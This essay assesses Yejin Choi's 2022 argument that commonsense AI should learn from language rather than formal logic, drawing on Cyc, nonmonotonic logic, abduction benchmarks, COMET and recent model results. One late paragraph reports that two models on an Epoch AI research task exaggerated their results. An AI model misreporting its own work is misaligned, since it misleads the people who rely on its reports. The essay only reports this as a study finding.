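# Yejin Choi's Essay "The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence" and How Its Claims Held Up After ChatGPT

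## What the essay argues, and why it rejects formal logic

*The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* is an essay by the computer scientist Yejin Choi about why machines lack the common sense that people use without effort, one of the oldest problems in artificial intelligence. It appeared in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Choi was then a professor at the University of Washington and led Mosaic, a research project on common sense at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so the essay records what a leading researcher on the problem thought just before language models became widely known.

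Common sense here means everyday background knowledge of how the physical and social world works, and the ability to reason with it. Slides from an earlier talk in *Commonsense AI* (Choi, 2021) illustrate it with the headline "Cheeseburger Stabbing". Grammatically, the headline could mean that someone stabbed a cheeseburger, that a cheeseburger stabbed someone, that one cheeseburger stabbed another, or that someone stabbed someone else in a quarrel over a cheeseburger. Although the headline doesn't say so, readers know that nobody can stab with a cheeseburger and that newspapers report attacks on people, not food, so they immediately choose the last meaning.

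Choi writes that until a few years earlier "commonsense" had been a taboo word for anyone who wanted the mainstream of the field to take them seriously. The slides put the taboo at about 2017 and list the attitudes behind it: common sense was a research topic of the 1970s and 80s, nobody should work on it because it would not work, and it was better not to say the word. Attitudes then changed quickly. In 2020 Choi and four colleagues taught a tutorial on common sense at the main conference on computational linguistics, and 1,300 of some 5,000 registered participants attended.

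### GPT-3 and Cyc

Choi's argument sets two technologies against each other. The newer one is the language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The best-known example in early 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes, and OpenAI had tuned them on roughly 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the web. Training consists of showing the network a stretch of text and nudging the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of such steps:

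P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Nobody types in facts about burgers or knives. If the parameters come to reflect such facts, it is because they help to predict text.

The older technology is formal logic. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in the late 1950s that researchers should write down what everyone knows as logical sentences, in a database that any program could consult. The largest attempt is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat launched in 1984. Lenat's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse that someone led into the barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns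 don't. If the word were "roof" instead of "head", "its" would refer to the barn. From such a sentence a Cyc employee would extract "horses have heads", generalise it to "animals have heads", and enter the result by hand in a logical language called CycL.

Lenat and Marcus also show how a machine reasons with such entries. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has six rules: people love their children; a daughter is one of one's children; a first step is a significant accomplishment; someone who sees an event knows who did what; learning that a loved one has accomplished something makes a person happy; happy people smile. In logic the rule about love reads

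∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that every person loves anyone whose parent they are. The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, that the person is not smiling, and combines statements two at a time. The rule about daughters and the rule about love yield "people love their daughters". Together with the facts of the scene, that yields "this person loves this daughter". After about half a dozen more steps the program reaches a contradiction, rejects the assumption, and answers that the person is smiling. The chain of steps doubles as the explanation.

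Over four decades, Cyc grew to 30 million rules, cost 200 million dollars and took 2,000 person-years of work, according to Liu's *Cyc*, which finds no evidence that the system ever became generally intelligent. Lenat had expected the hand-written rules to prime a "knowledge pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading and by running its own experiments (Liu, quoted in Tsai (2025), *Obituary for Cyc*). Cyc never reached that stage. The psychologist Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, is kinder in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, where he calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure and points out how few AI companies last 40 years. Cycorp, the firm behind Cyc, sells reasoning software for purposes such as hospital operations and supply chains, which is far from what Lenat set out to build.

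### Choi's argument

Choi begins with what she calls intuitive reasoning, the instant and effortless inferences people make about a scene or event they see only in part. Her example is a drawing of two monsters in a tunnel, which viewers immediately see as a chase. She makes four claims about such inferences and bases her case against formal logic on them.

People produce an intuitive inference directly, without picking it from a list of candidates. Nobody looking at the drawing first rules out that the monsters are running backwards or standing on one foot, and thinking up such alternatives takes work. Choi contrasts this with the usual tests in machine learning, where a program scores every label in a fixed set and returns the highest. She finds a closer parallel in thinking out loud, where people start a sentence before they know how it will end, and she notes that GPT-3 also generates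 text one word at a time.

Choi next argues that people build new concepts out of existing ones without limit, so there are far more things to infer than there are words, let alone labels. In her view, any set of categories that a researcher defines in advance, including logical notation, will leave gaps. Only natural language, used in whole sentences rather than single words, can express everything a person might infer. She adds that people learn about the world largely through language, ambiguous as it is, and never through logical forms.

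The essay also claims that intuitive inferences draw on a lot of background knowledge and are defeasible, meaning that a reasonable person may withdraw them after learning more.

Choi's first objection to formal logic is about its purpose. Logic has a strong intellectual appeal because true premises guarantee a true conclusion. But people reason intuitively to guess what probably explains the little they can see. A method restricted to what must be true would hardly ever infer the chase in the tunnel, since nothing in the drawing guarantees it.

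The second objection, which Choi calls the bigger challenge, is about scale. A logical system needs variables and rules before it can infer anything, and researchers in the field almost always work as if an oracle will provide them. "There is no such oracle", she writes. Nobody knows how to produce enough rules automatically, and those that scientists have written by hand have repeatedly proved too narrow and brittle. New situations also require concepts and rules that nobody has thought of yet.

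Attaching probabilities to the rules would let the system draw uncertain conclusions and revise them, but Choi argues that the system would still have too few rules. In the example of the smiling parent, suppose that each of the six rules holds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All six then hold together about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74), which is a more accurate answer than a flat "yes". But if the parent is watching through a phone and worrying about the battery, the program can't use that information, because none of the six rules covers phones.

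Choi objects to limiting probabilities to a small, fixed set of things, not to probability itself. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Yejin Choi* (2022), the profile that accompanied her fellowship that October, she found both logic and conditional probabilities too rigid for common sense. But a language model also consists entirely of conditional probabilities, as the formula above shows.

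### Logics that allow for exceptions

The objection about purpose holds against classical logic but not against logic in general, because from the late 1970s on logicians built systems for the kind of conclusion Choi has in mind. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Nonmonotonic logics give up this property. They allow a reasoner to conclude from "Tweety is a bird" and "birds usually fly" that Tweety flies, and to withdraw that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin.

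Two of these systems became standard. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter developed, a rule has an extra clause that checks for consistency: if x is a bird, and nothing known rules out that x flies, conclude that x flies. McCarthy's circumscription gets there by another route. The rule says that a bird flies unless it is abnormal in the relevant respect,

∀x ((bird(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x)) ⇒ flies(x))

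and the logic then treats as few things as abnormal as the known facts permit. Tweety counts as a normal bird until some fact forces the opposite. *Know Your Exceptions* presents both methods as refinements of a cruder idea, the closed world assumption, under which anything absent from the database counts as false.

Choi knew of this work. She describes abductive reasoning (inference to an explanation) and counterfactual reasoning as nonmonotonic, and her endnote cites the 2019 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), which opens by describing a family of formal frameworks for defeasible inference. But the essay never discusses those frameworks as rivals, so its passage on the purpose of logic reads as if logicians had only ever cared about certainty. That is unfair to them, and her case must rest mainly on scale.

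McCarthy himself offers unexpected support for the essay on this point. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, the published version of his Turing Award lecture, he reviewed the state of the field in 1986. He explains how nonmonotonic reasoning handles exceptions such as penguins, dead birds, and birds whose feet are set in concrete, but concedes that even with this tool "the general common sense database still seems elusive". Whenever he and his colleagues settled on some axioms, they could think of situations in which the axioms did not apply. A nonmonotonic logic allows for exceptions, but people still have to supply the rules and often the exceptions as well.

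Logics that allow for exceptions may even add to the common sense that people have to write down. Penguins are exceptional birds because they do not fly, but a program should still be able to conclude that they have wings. Some of these logics do not allow that conclusion, because one abnormality blocks every other typical property of birds, a defect that specialists call the drowning problem. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports one proposal, which is to use causal relations to decide which properties to keep. Strong forelimb muscles are related to flying, so the program should not ascribe them to a bird that cannot fly, but it can still ascribe unrelated traits. This is sensible, but to apply it the program must already know which traits of birds are related to each other, and somebody has to write down that knowledge too.

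### Replies from the logic side

Lenat and Marcus published the best defence of the logical approach in July 2023, a few weeks before Lenat's death. They do not mention Choi's essay, but they answer both of her objections. On her objection about the purpose of logic, they agree that nearly everything people know is true only by default. In their account, the Cyc system therefore gathers arguments for and against each answer and favours the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, so Fred, a Spaniard, probably does too. But Fred lives in Vitoria, where (in their example) most people speak Basque, and Cyc favours this second argument because it is more specific.

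On scale, they answer that the number of facts overstates the labour involved. A list of every pair of distinct individuals, such as Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse, would run to more than 10²⁰ entries. Rules such as "no moose is a mouse" would reduce this to about a hundred million for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead loaded the biologists' classification of species and added one rule, which assumes that two groups share no members unless one contains the other. They estimate that such generalisations cut the work from a trillion person-hours to a few million.

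It is a good argument. A few well-chosen rules can cover an enormous number of cases, so Choi should have used "too narrow" more carefully. But the example suits the method unusually well, because biologists had already spent more than two centuries classifying living things into a tree. Nobody has a comparable tree of human motives, or of the things that can go wrong at a birthday party.

Another detail in the same paper weakens its case. Searching for proofs gets slower as a logical language becomes more expressive, and Cyc's language is very expressive. The team therefore wrote more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules, including one for balancing chemical equations. When an application ran too slowly, they asked human experts what shortcuts they used, and often turned the answer into a new module. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort, but switched it off after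 Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. So Cyc's makers had to write many of its reasoning methods by hand, as well as its rules. Choi's objection about scale covers only the rules, and on this evidence she could have extended it to the reasoning methods.

Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and they propose using language models to help extend it. They report a trial in which GPT-3 translated into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked right at first glance, but the formula had the date, rather than the person, doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought such output might still be close enough for Cyc to repair, and they imagined language models turning text into logic sentence by sentence while Cyc checked the results. If that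 worked, Choi's missing oracle would exist in the form of a system that had learned from ordinary language.

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, two veterans of logic-based AI, agree with Choi that neither Cyc nor the formal theories ever produced a system with robust common sense. But they reject framing the problem as a choice between logic and language. In their view, researchers collected knowledge and neglected its use. They define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to pursue practical goals, for example by noticing that a routine has gone wrong and recalling the one thing that matters. They compare the logical systems to calculators that wait for somebody to enter a question, and they fault COMET, Choi's own neural model, for the same focus on accumulating knowledge. If they are right, switching from logic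 to language still leaves the problem of how to use knowledge. Choi partly answers this objection, since she sees no sharp boundary between knowledge and reasoning, but she says little about goals or action.

### What ChatGPT settled

ChatGPT was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on human examples and ratings. It answered plain-language questions in plain language on nearly any subject, and no one had written a logical axiom for any of it. This was not a controlled test of language against logic, because OpenAI also had far more data and computing power than Cycorp. But Choi's argument accounts for that difference. She held that switching to language would let researchers on common sense benefit from large neural networks. The reason is that the web holds an immense amount of text and almost no logic. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, Lenat and Marcus conceded the point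 on breadth, writing that Cyc's command of language was certainly not as good as ChatGPT's. In 1986 McCarthy had written that he might be discouraged from the logical project if people with nonlogical approaches had significant success in achieving generality. He died in 2011, before ChatGPT was released, but it is hard to think of a better candidate for such a success.

Lenat and Marcus still argued against text as a source of common sense because people seldom write down what everybody knows. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe finds only pages on related questions, and ChatGPT answered wrongly when they asked it whether Vladimir Putin believes it. The gap is real, though probably smaller than they suggest. A story about a cat trapped in an airtight box makes sense only if cats breathe, so a network that learns to predict how such stories continue can learn the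 fact without ever seeing it stated.

Text proved better than formal logic both as material to learn from and as a means of communication. But a trained model stores billions of numbers rather than sentences or formulas, and Choi's argument for language over logic does not settle how those numbers represent a cat.

Formal languages are still used for the work they were designed for. Language models write programs in Python or C, which a machine executes by fixed rules. They also write mathematical proofs for checkers such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Neither of Choi's objections applies in these cases, because a proof is supposed to establish what must be true, and the designers of a programming language or proof checker specify all its rules in advance. Her argument holds for everyday life, where no one can specify all the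 rules.

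## Abductive and defeasible reasoning

To show what logic misses, Choi uses *Terror Subterra*, an optical illusion by the psychologist Roger Shepard that depicts two monsters in a tunnel. Computer vision systems of 2022 could report that literal content. According to Choi, people also infer that the monsters are running, that the one behind is chasing the one in front, that the chaser is hostile and that the other is afraid. They see these emotions in the monsters' faces, although Shepard drew both faces exactly alike.

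These inferences are all defeasible. Viewers who learn that the monsters are practising a dance will no longer infer a chase, hostility or fear, but they still have no reason to doubt that the monsters are running. If they learn instead that both monsters are kind-hearted, they may still infer a chase but take it for a game. Each new fact defeats some inferences but not others, and viewers need to know something about dances and games to tell which. Nonmonotonic logics had the same difficulty in working out that penguins still have wings even though they can't fly.

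Choi classes these inferences as abduction, the American philosopher Charles Peirce's term for reasoning from partial observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, and induction generalises from cases to a rule. Her essay illustrates all three with the monsters:

| Kind of inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Two monsters run down a tunnel, and the front one is Jack. | Jack is running. |
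| Induction | One monster in the tunnel is running. A second comes in and starts to run too. | Every monster in the tunnel is running. |
| Abduction | Two monsters are running, one behind the other. | The second is chasing the first and means it harm. |

### Whether only abduction yields new information

Choi goes on to claim that only abduction produces new information. Deduction and induction, in her view, merely regurgitate what the premises already contain.

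This is wrong for induction, and the odd example in the table obscures the error. If the two monsters are the only ones in the tunnel, the conclusion merely counts them and follows with certainty, so it is a deduction. Ordinary induction draws conclusions about cases nobody has observed. Someone who has watched forty monsters run through the tunnel and expects the forty-first to run has gone beyond the evidence and may be mistaken. Philosophers usually hold that inductive conclusions go beyond their premises, and Peirce agreed.

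Peirce's own remark about abduction is narrower than Choi's, and her contrast holds up much better in his version. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), which Choi co-wrote, quotes him as calling abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new ideas". New information doesn't always contain a new idea. The forecast about the forty-first monster is new information, but it uses only the ideas of monsters and running, which were already in the premises. The abductive conclusion introduces chasing and hostility, which no premise mentions.

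She is right about deduction in a strict sense, since a valid conclusion never goes beyond its premises, but people don't know everything that follows from what they know. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the least total weight. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three credit the main ideas entirely to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The algorithm's correctness follows from definitions that have been in textbooks for generations, yet nobody knew it. "Regurgitation" is therefore a poor word for the result, although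 finding it probably also took some inspired guessing and so was not pure deduction.

Choi's account of abduction also treats two tasks as one: thinking of a hypothesis and choosing the best of several. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, separates them, and test scores are hard to interpret without that distinction. A questionnaire that asks whether the monsters are chasing or dancing supplies both hypotheses, so it tests only the choice between them.

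### Tests from 2019 and 2020

Bhagavatula's team built a dataset called ART that tests both abilities. They took the first and last sentences of about 20,000 five-sentence stories and asked crowdworkers what had happened in between. Workers then changed up to five words of a good answer to make it implausible. In the choosing task, a model sees the first and last sentences and must pick the better of two hypotheses about what happened between them.

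One of their examples concerns Carl, who goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude or the shop had only corn tortillas. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h given the observations O₁ and O₂ is proportional to a product:

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) × P(h | O₁)

A good hypothesis is likely given the first observation, and the two together make the second observation likely. Rude cashiers frustrate all kinds of customers, but corn tortillas frustrate only someone who needed the other kind. A model that uses the frustration but not the errand will therefore choose the rude cashier as the explanation.

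The best model was BERT, a Google language model that the team trained further on ART. It chose correctly 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.4 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Part of the gap exists because the team kept only pairs of hypotheses that were hard for BERT to tell apart. Before this filtering, BERT had scored 88 percent. When the team filtered with another model, GPT, BERT reached 72 percent and GPT dropped to 53. Writing a hypothesis was harder than choosing one. Human judges accepted about 45 percent of the best program's explanations and 96 percent of those people wrote.

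The main evidence on defeasible inference came from *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020), another paper Choi co-wrote. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an update. In one example, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. Learning that the dog is a sheep dog makes the hypothesis more likely, while learning that the men are wearing backpacks makes it less likely. The researchers collected such updates for image captions, everyday events and social norms.

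RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, could tell strengthening from weakening updates about as well as people, with 78 to 86 percent accuracy compared with 78 to 88. But it still scored 65 to 72 percent when it saw only the update, so the crowdworkers' phrasing must have revealed many answers. The best model at writing updates, a large version of OpenAI's GPT-2, succeeded 62 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 78 to 87 percent for people. For a third to a half of the items, GPT-2 models wrote the same sentence both as a reason to believe the hypothesis and as a reason to doubt it. In *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*, Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a model to explain why an update mattered, but most of its explanations were trivial.

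### DeLorean

Choi's essay presents an algorithm called DeLorean as a way forward. Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, including Choi, had described it in *Back to the Future* (2020). A language model that writes from left to right can continue the opening of a story, but it can't use an ending that comes later. DeLorean gets around this with a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, without further training for the task.

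The opening is X, the known ending is Z and the missing middle is Y. GPT-2 first generates a draft continuation from X. For each position in the draft, the algorithm keeps GPT-2's scores for every token in its vocabulary, because scores, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

In the backward pass, the algorithm puts the ending after the draft and measures how badly GPT-2 predicts it:

L = −Σ log P(zₙ | X, Y, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

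The worse the draft prepares for the ending, the larger L becomes. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, then works out how a small change in each score would affect L. Training would use this information to adjust the model's parameters. DeLorean leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the draft:

backward score = old score − λ × (gradient of L)

Here λ sets the size of the step. The new draft suits the ending better but may no longer be good English. So in the forward pass GPT-2 goes through it from left to right and computes fresh scores for each position, given X and the positions it has already revised. The algorithm mixes the two sets of scores, with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

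new score = γ × forward score + (1 − γ) × backward score

It then turns the scores into words, saves the result as a candidate and starts the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, BERT picks the candidate that fits best between X and Z.

For a story that ends with a totaled car, DeLorean generated the middle sentence "car is hit by a car". Crowdworkers rated how well the middle sentence fit the beginning and ending in 100 test items. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeLorean scored 0.30, GPT-2 without the backward passes but with the same selection by BERT scored 0.24, and people scored 0.78. When the workers compared sentences directly, they preferred the human one in 86 percent of cases and DeLorean's in 3 percent. Choi mentions in her essay that DeLorean beat other programs, but not how far it fell short of people.

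A simpler solution to the problem that DeLorean solved is to put the ending before the opening, so that the model has both as input when it starts to write. The DeLorean team tried this, and GPT-2 scored only 0.11 without BERT. GPT-2 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it had no guidance on what to do with the ending. Later models follow instructions because of post-training (further training after next-word prediction, on human examples, ratings or checkable tasks).

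### How current models do

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 27 datasets, including ART, with ordinary prompts and no special algorithm. The four larger models chose the right hypothesis on ART 88 to 94 percent of the time, about the human level reported in 2019. The sample was only 50 stories, and some models may have seen the answers in training because ART has been public for years. On the other hand, the eight did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Asking the larger models to reason step by step before answering made little difference.

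The same study also tested Jev, a commercial system that picks among options and generates no text. It scored 87 percent on ART. Choi contrasts human intuition with choosing from a list, and Jev's score shows that choosing from a list doesn't require generating text on ART's short stories. On long detective stories, where many clues bear on the answer, Jev scored 36 percent and the best language model scored 73 percent.

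When the eight models had to write explanations for the ART stories, they averaged 38 percent. This doesn't mean that models have got worse since 2019, because people then judged whether an explanation worked, whereas AbductionBench uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference explanation. A sensible explanation that nobody anticipated may therefore count as an error. On another dataset of open-ended explanations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored 79 percent under the same kind of judging. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what Peirce had in mind. It uses no reference answers and instead checks whether each hypothesis fits the observations and makes predictions about new cases, and whether a set of hypotheses is varied.

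Small models still gain from specialised training. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on abductive problems other than ART. They rewarded the models for correct answers, for accounting for the evidence, and for reasoning from the evidence towards the explanation. Scores rose from 65–74 percent to 72–80 percent on ART, and from 81–86 percent to 88–92 percent on a version of Rudinger's classification task. When they gave two of the models the same amount of training on general reasoning problems instead, average performance fell slightly.

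One of their examples shows why the reasoning matters as well as the answer. Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling, and the model must choose whether he made a wish with a penny or on a shooting star. A model rewarded during training only for correct answers chose the star, explaining that he saw it reflected in the water. Inventing extra facts like this can make almost any hypothesis fit the observations.

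The models do worst at withdrawing a conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models in conversations about things with made-up names, such as "Kitylu", so that no model could rely on remembered facts. Each conversation starts with some general rules, then adds facts one at a time, and the model is asked after each whether a conclusion still holds. A formal procedure determines the right answer. *DERELAB* measured how much more accurate a model was when a new fact supported its current belief than when one defeated it. With general rules that allow exceptions, the difference was 94 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which gave up a defeated conclusion only 3.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet changed its answer in only 20 percent of these cases.

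When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before each answer, the difference fell from 67 points to 1. Reasoning does not guarantee a small difference, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and had a difference of 67 points. The study has no human comparison. Its made-up words also remove the background knowledge people use to reinterpret a chase when they learn it is part of a dance rehearsal, so the study tests the logic of exceptions more than common sense.

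AbductionBench found that models also stuck to their first answers on real material. The models had to name the hacker group behind a series of attacks while evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5 percent of 400 runs they gave the same name at every turn, although only about a fifth of the final answers were correct. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, and some models may not have known the groups, so the result is probably worse than what users would get. Still, *Wiring the 'Why'* judges abduction in language models to be at an early stage, and that judgment fits the revision of hypotheses much better than it fits abduction in short everyday stories. None of these results shows a need for an algorithm like DeLorean, and the remedies that worked were more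 reasoning or better training.

### Hypotheses that nobody has written down

In an interview in Laude Institute's *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), recorded at the NeurIPS AI conference in December 2025, Choi repeated that induction and deduction mostly regurgitate what one already knows. She also worried that all the data AI developers use, including problems written by experts and text generated by models, stays close to what is on the internet. She said that models therefore interpolate, with perhaps a little "inductive closure and deductive closure" of human knowledge. She doubted that such data could teach a model to find the cure for cancer, which is not on the internet.

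The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. In mathematics this closure is enormous. It contains every theorem anyone will ever prove from the accepted axioms, including the spanning tree result, so a system confined to it could still make discoveries for centuries.

Historical ciphers are a better test of abduction, since a codebreaker has to guess a key and a message that would explain the marks on the page. In *Mixed feelings* (2026), AFP reported that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of these ciphers that autumn. The engineer Carter Church needed six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had helped to crack most of the list within weeks. The solutions were not on the internet, but plenty of material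 about old languages and codebreaking was, so "near the internet" is a weak limit if it covers these cases.

Scientific hypotheses also need experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and draw the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. That is hard to explain as mere interpolation, although the researchers had set the problems.

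Choi's best support comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models came closer to matching it, but they already knew of the method.

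These failures came from older models than the one behind the spanning tree algorithm, so they can't show that AI never has new ideas. They may show that AI has new ideas more readily when the ideas are easy to check. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, and a wrong cipher key usually produces gibberish. But judging a new training method takes expensive experiments, and judging a cancer drug takes years of trials in patients.

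## Combining neural networks with symbolic knowledge

DeLorean left GPT-2's parameters unchanged and altered only the search for an explanation. COMET, another system in Choi's essay, is a language model trained further on ATOMIC, a large collection of everyday statements. Choi calls the result a neuro-symbolic blend and writes that COMET's ability to handle new situations would have been "unattainable" without that blend.

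### ATOMIC and COMET

ATOMIC is a knowledge graph, a collection of explicit statements that link two items by a named relation. The first item is often an event, such as "X runs out of steam". One relation, for what a person wants next, links this event to "to get some energy". Another, for what the person does as a result, links it to "drinks some water". *COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) presented an edition with 1.33 million statements and 23 relations. Nine relations cover motives, reactions and other social matters, seven cover physical objects, and seven cover the causes, order and obstacles of events. Crowdworkers wrote most of the statements. More than 100,000 statements record obstacles, which can prevent what people would normally expect to happen. For example, someone who wants to adopt a cat may find out that they are allergic.

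Like Cyc, ATOMIC depends on people to write down its knowledge, and Hwang and colleagues doubt that any hand-built graph will ever cover every situation. ATOMIC's 23 relations are also categories fixed in advance, which Choi herself warns against, although the items they link are free text.

Choi's way out is to treat the graph as a textbook for a neural network and not as a database to look things up in. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, started with GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, which had already learned to predict ordinary text. They then trained it to complete statements from the original, smaller ATOMIC by minimising

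L = −Σ log P(oₜ | s, r, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

Here s is the event, r is the relation, and o₁, o₂ and so on are the tokens of the completion that a crowdworker wrote. As in DeLorean, L measures how badly the network predicts a text. The sum covers only the completion, so L doesn't depend on how well the network predicts the event itself. After training, a user can enter any event in plain English and choose a relation, and the network writes the completion.

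Human raters found 77.5 percent of COMET's first-choice completions plausible, compared with 86 percent of the statements people had written. Much of COMET's knowledge came from its earlier training on ordinary text. Bosselut's team also trained COMET on ConceptNet, an older graph, where the only training statement about mangoes was that people use them for salsa. COMET still completed "mango is a" with "fruit", while an identical network trained only on the graph completed it with "spice".

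### Gary and the matches

The essay's main demonstration of COMET began as an argument on Twitter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020), Gary Marcus asked GPT-2 in October 2019 what you typically start when you stack kindling and logs in a fireplace and then drop some matches. GPT-2 answered "ick" and, on another try, "irc channel full of people". Marcus posted the answers to show that neural networks lacked common sense.

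Less than an hour before she was due to give a talk on COMET, Choi typed in "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches" and had it infer his reasons. The first two of its ten answers were that he "wanted to start a fire" and wanted "to make a fire", but some of the others made no sense. In the formula, her sentence was s, the relation for a person's intention was r, and the network generated o. Choi points out that ATOMIC does not cover stacking kindling and logs, so COMET could not have looked the answer up. The version in her essay adds that Gary probably first needed "to get a lighter", although he already had matches.

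COMET's result was a good reply to Marcus, but the comparison with GPT-2 was uneven because COMET received a question in the format it was trained on, while GPT-2 had to finish an awkward sentence. Marcus answered that COMET made decent guesses, but not consistently. Choi agreed that COMET relied on surface patterns and not on an understanding of concepts, and told Quanta Magazine that the remedy was to supply "more informative surface patterns".

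Hwang and colleagues ran a fairer test with 5,000 prompts about events left out of COMET's training on the graph. Crowdworkers accepted 84.5 percent of the completions from a COMET built on BART, a Facebook language model with about 400 million parameters. They accepted 73.0 percent of those from GPT-3, which is more than 400 times larger and had a few examples in its prompt. But the advantage depended on the underlying model. A COMET built on the largest GPT-2 scored 72.5 percent, no better than GPT-3, while the same GPT-2 without the graph scored 36.6 percent. Training GPT-2 on ATOMIC therefore roughly doubled its score, about the same gain as switching to GPT-3, a model 100 times larger, and giving it examples.

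ATOMIC may have worked more like a set of practice questions than like a textbook. Hwang's team reasoned that, since the test events were new, whatever COMET knew about them must have come from ordinary text. The graph may therefore have taught COMET less about the world than about how to express what it had already learned, which they call learning an "interface". Their results on obstacles support this. Raters found only 1.3 percent of GPT-2's answers plausible when it had no training on the graph, against 85 percent for the COMET built on BART. GPT-2's training text surely included plenty about things going wrong, so its low score probably came from misinterpreting the prompts.

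### A graph written by GPT-3

If language models already contain much of this knowledge, people may not need to write the graph themselves. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula, Choi and colleagues had GPT-3 write one instead. Knowledge distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. This version is symbolic because the outputs are statements people can read and judge. The team covered seven of ATOMIC's 23 relations, those about causes, motives, effects and obstacles.

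GPT-3 first wrote the events by continuing lists of ten, each drawn at random from 100 events that the team had picked out of ATOMIC. This produced 165,000 different events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written graph. A smaller and cheaper version of GPT-3 then wrote ten completions for every combination of event and relation. The prompts expressed each relation in ordinary words. For preconditions, the prompt gave ten worked examples and then a last line that stopped after "For this to happen", which the model completed. Removing duplicates left about 6.46 million statements.

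Many of the statements were wrong, such as one in which X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. The team therefore asked people to judge 10,000 statements and used 8,000 of these judgments to train RoBERTa as a critic that estimates whether a person would accept a statement. They discarded every statement that scored below a threshold and finally trained GPT-2 on the rest, as in COMET.

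| Graph (seven relations) | Statements | Accepted by human raters | Left after removing near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.61 million | 86.8% | 0.56 million |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.46 million | 78.5% | 4.38 million |
| Written by GPT-3, strictest critic | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.00 million |

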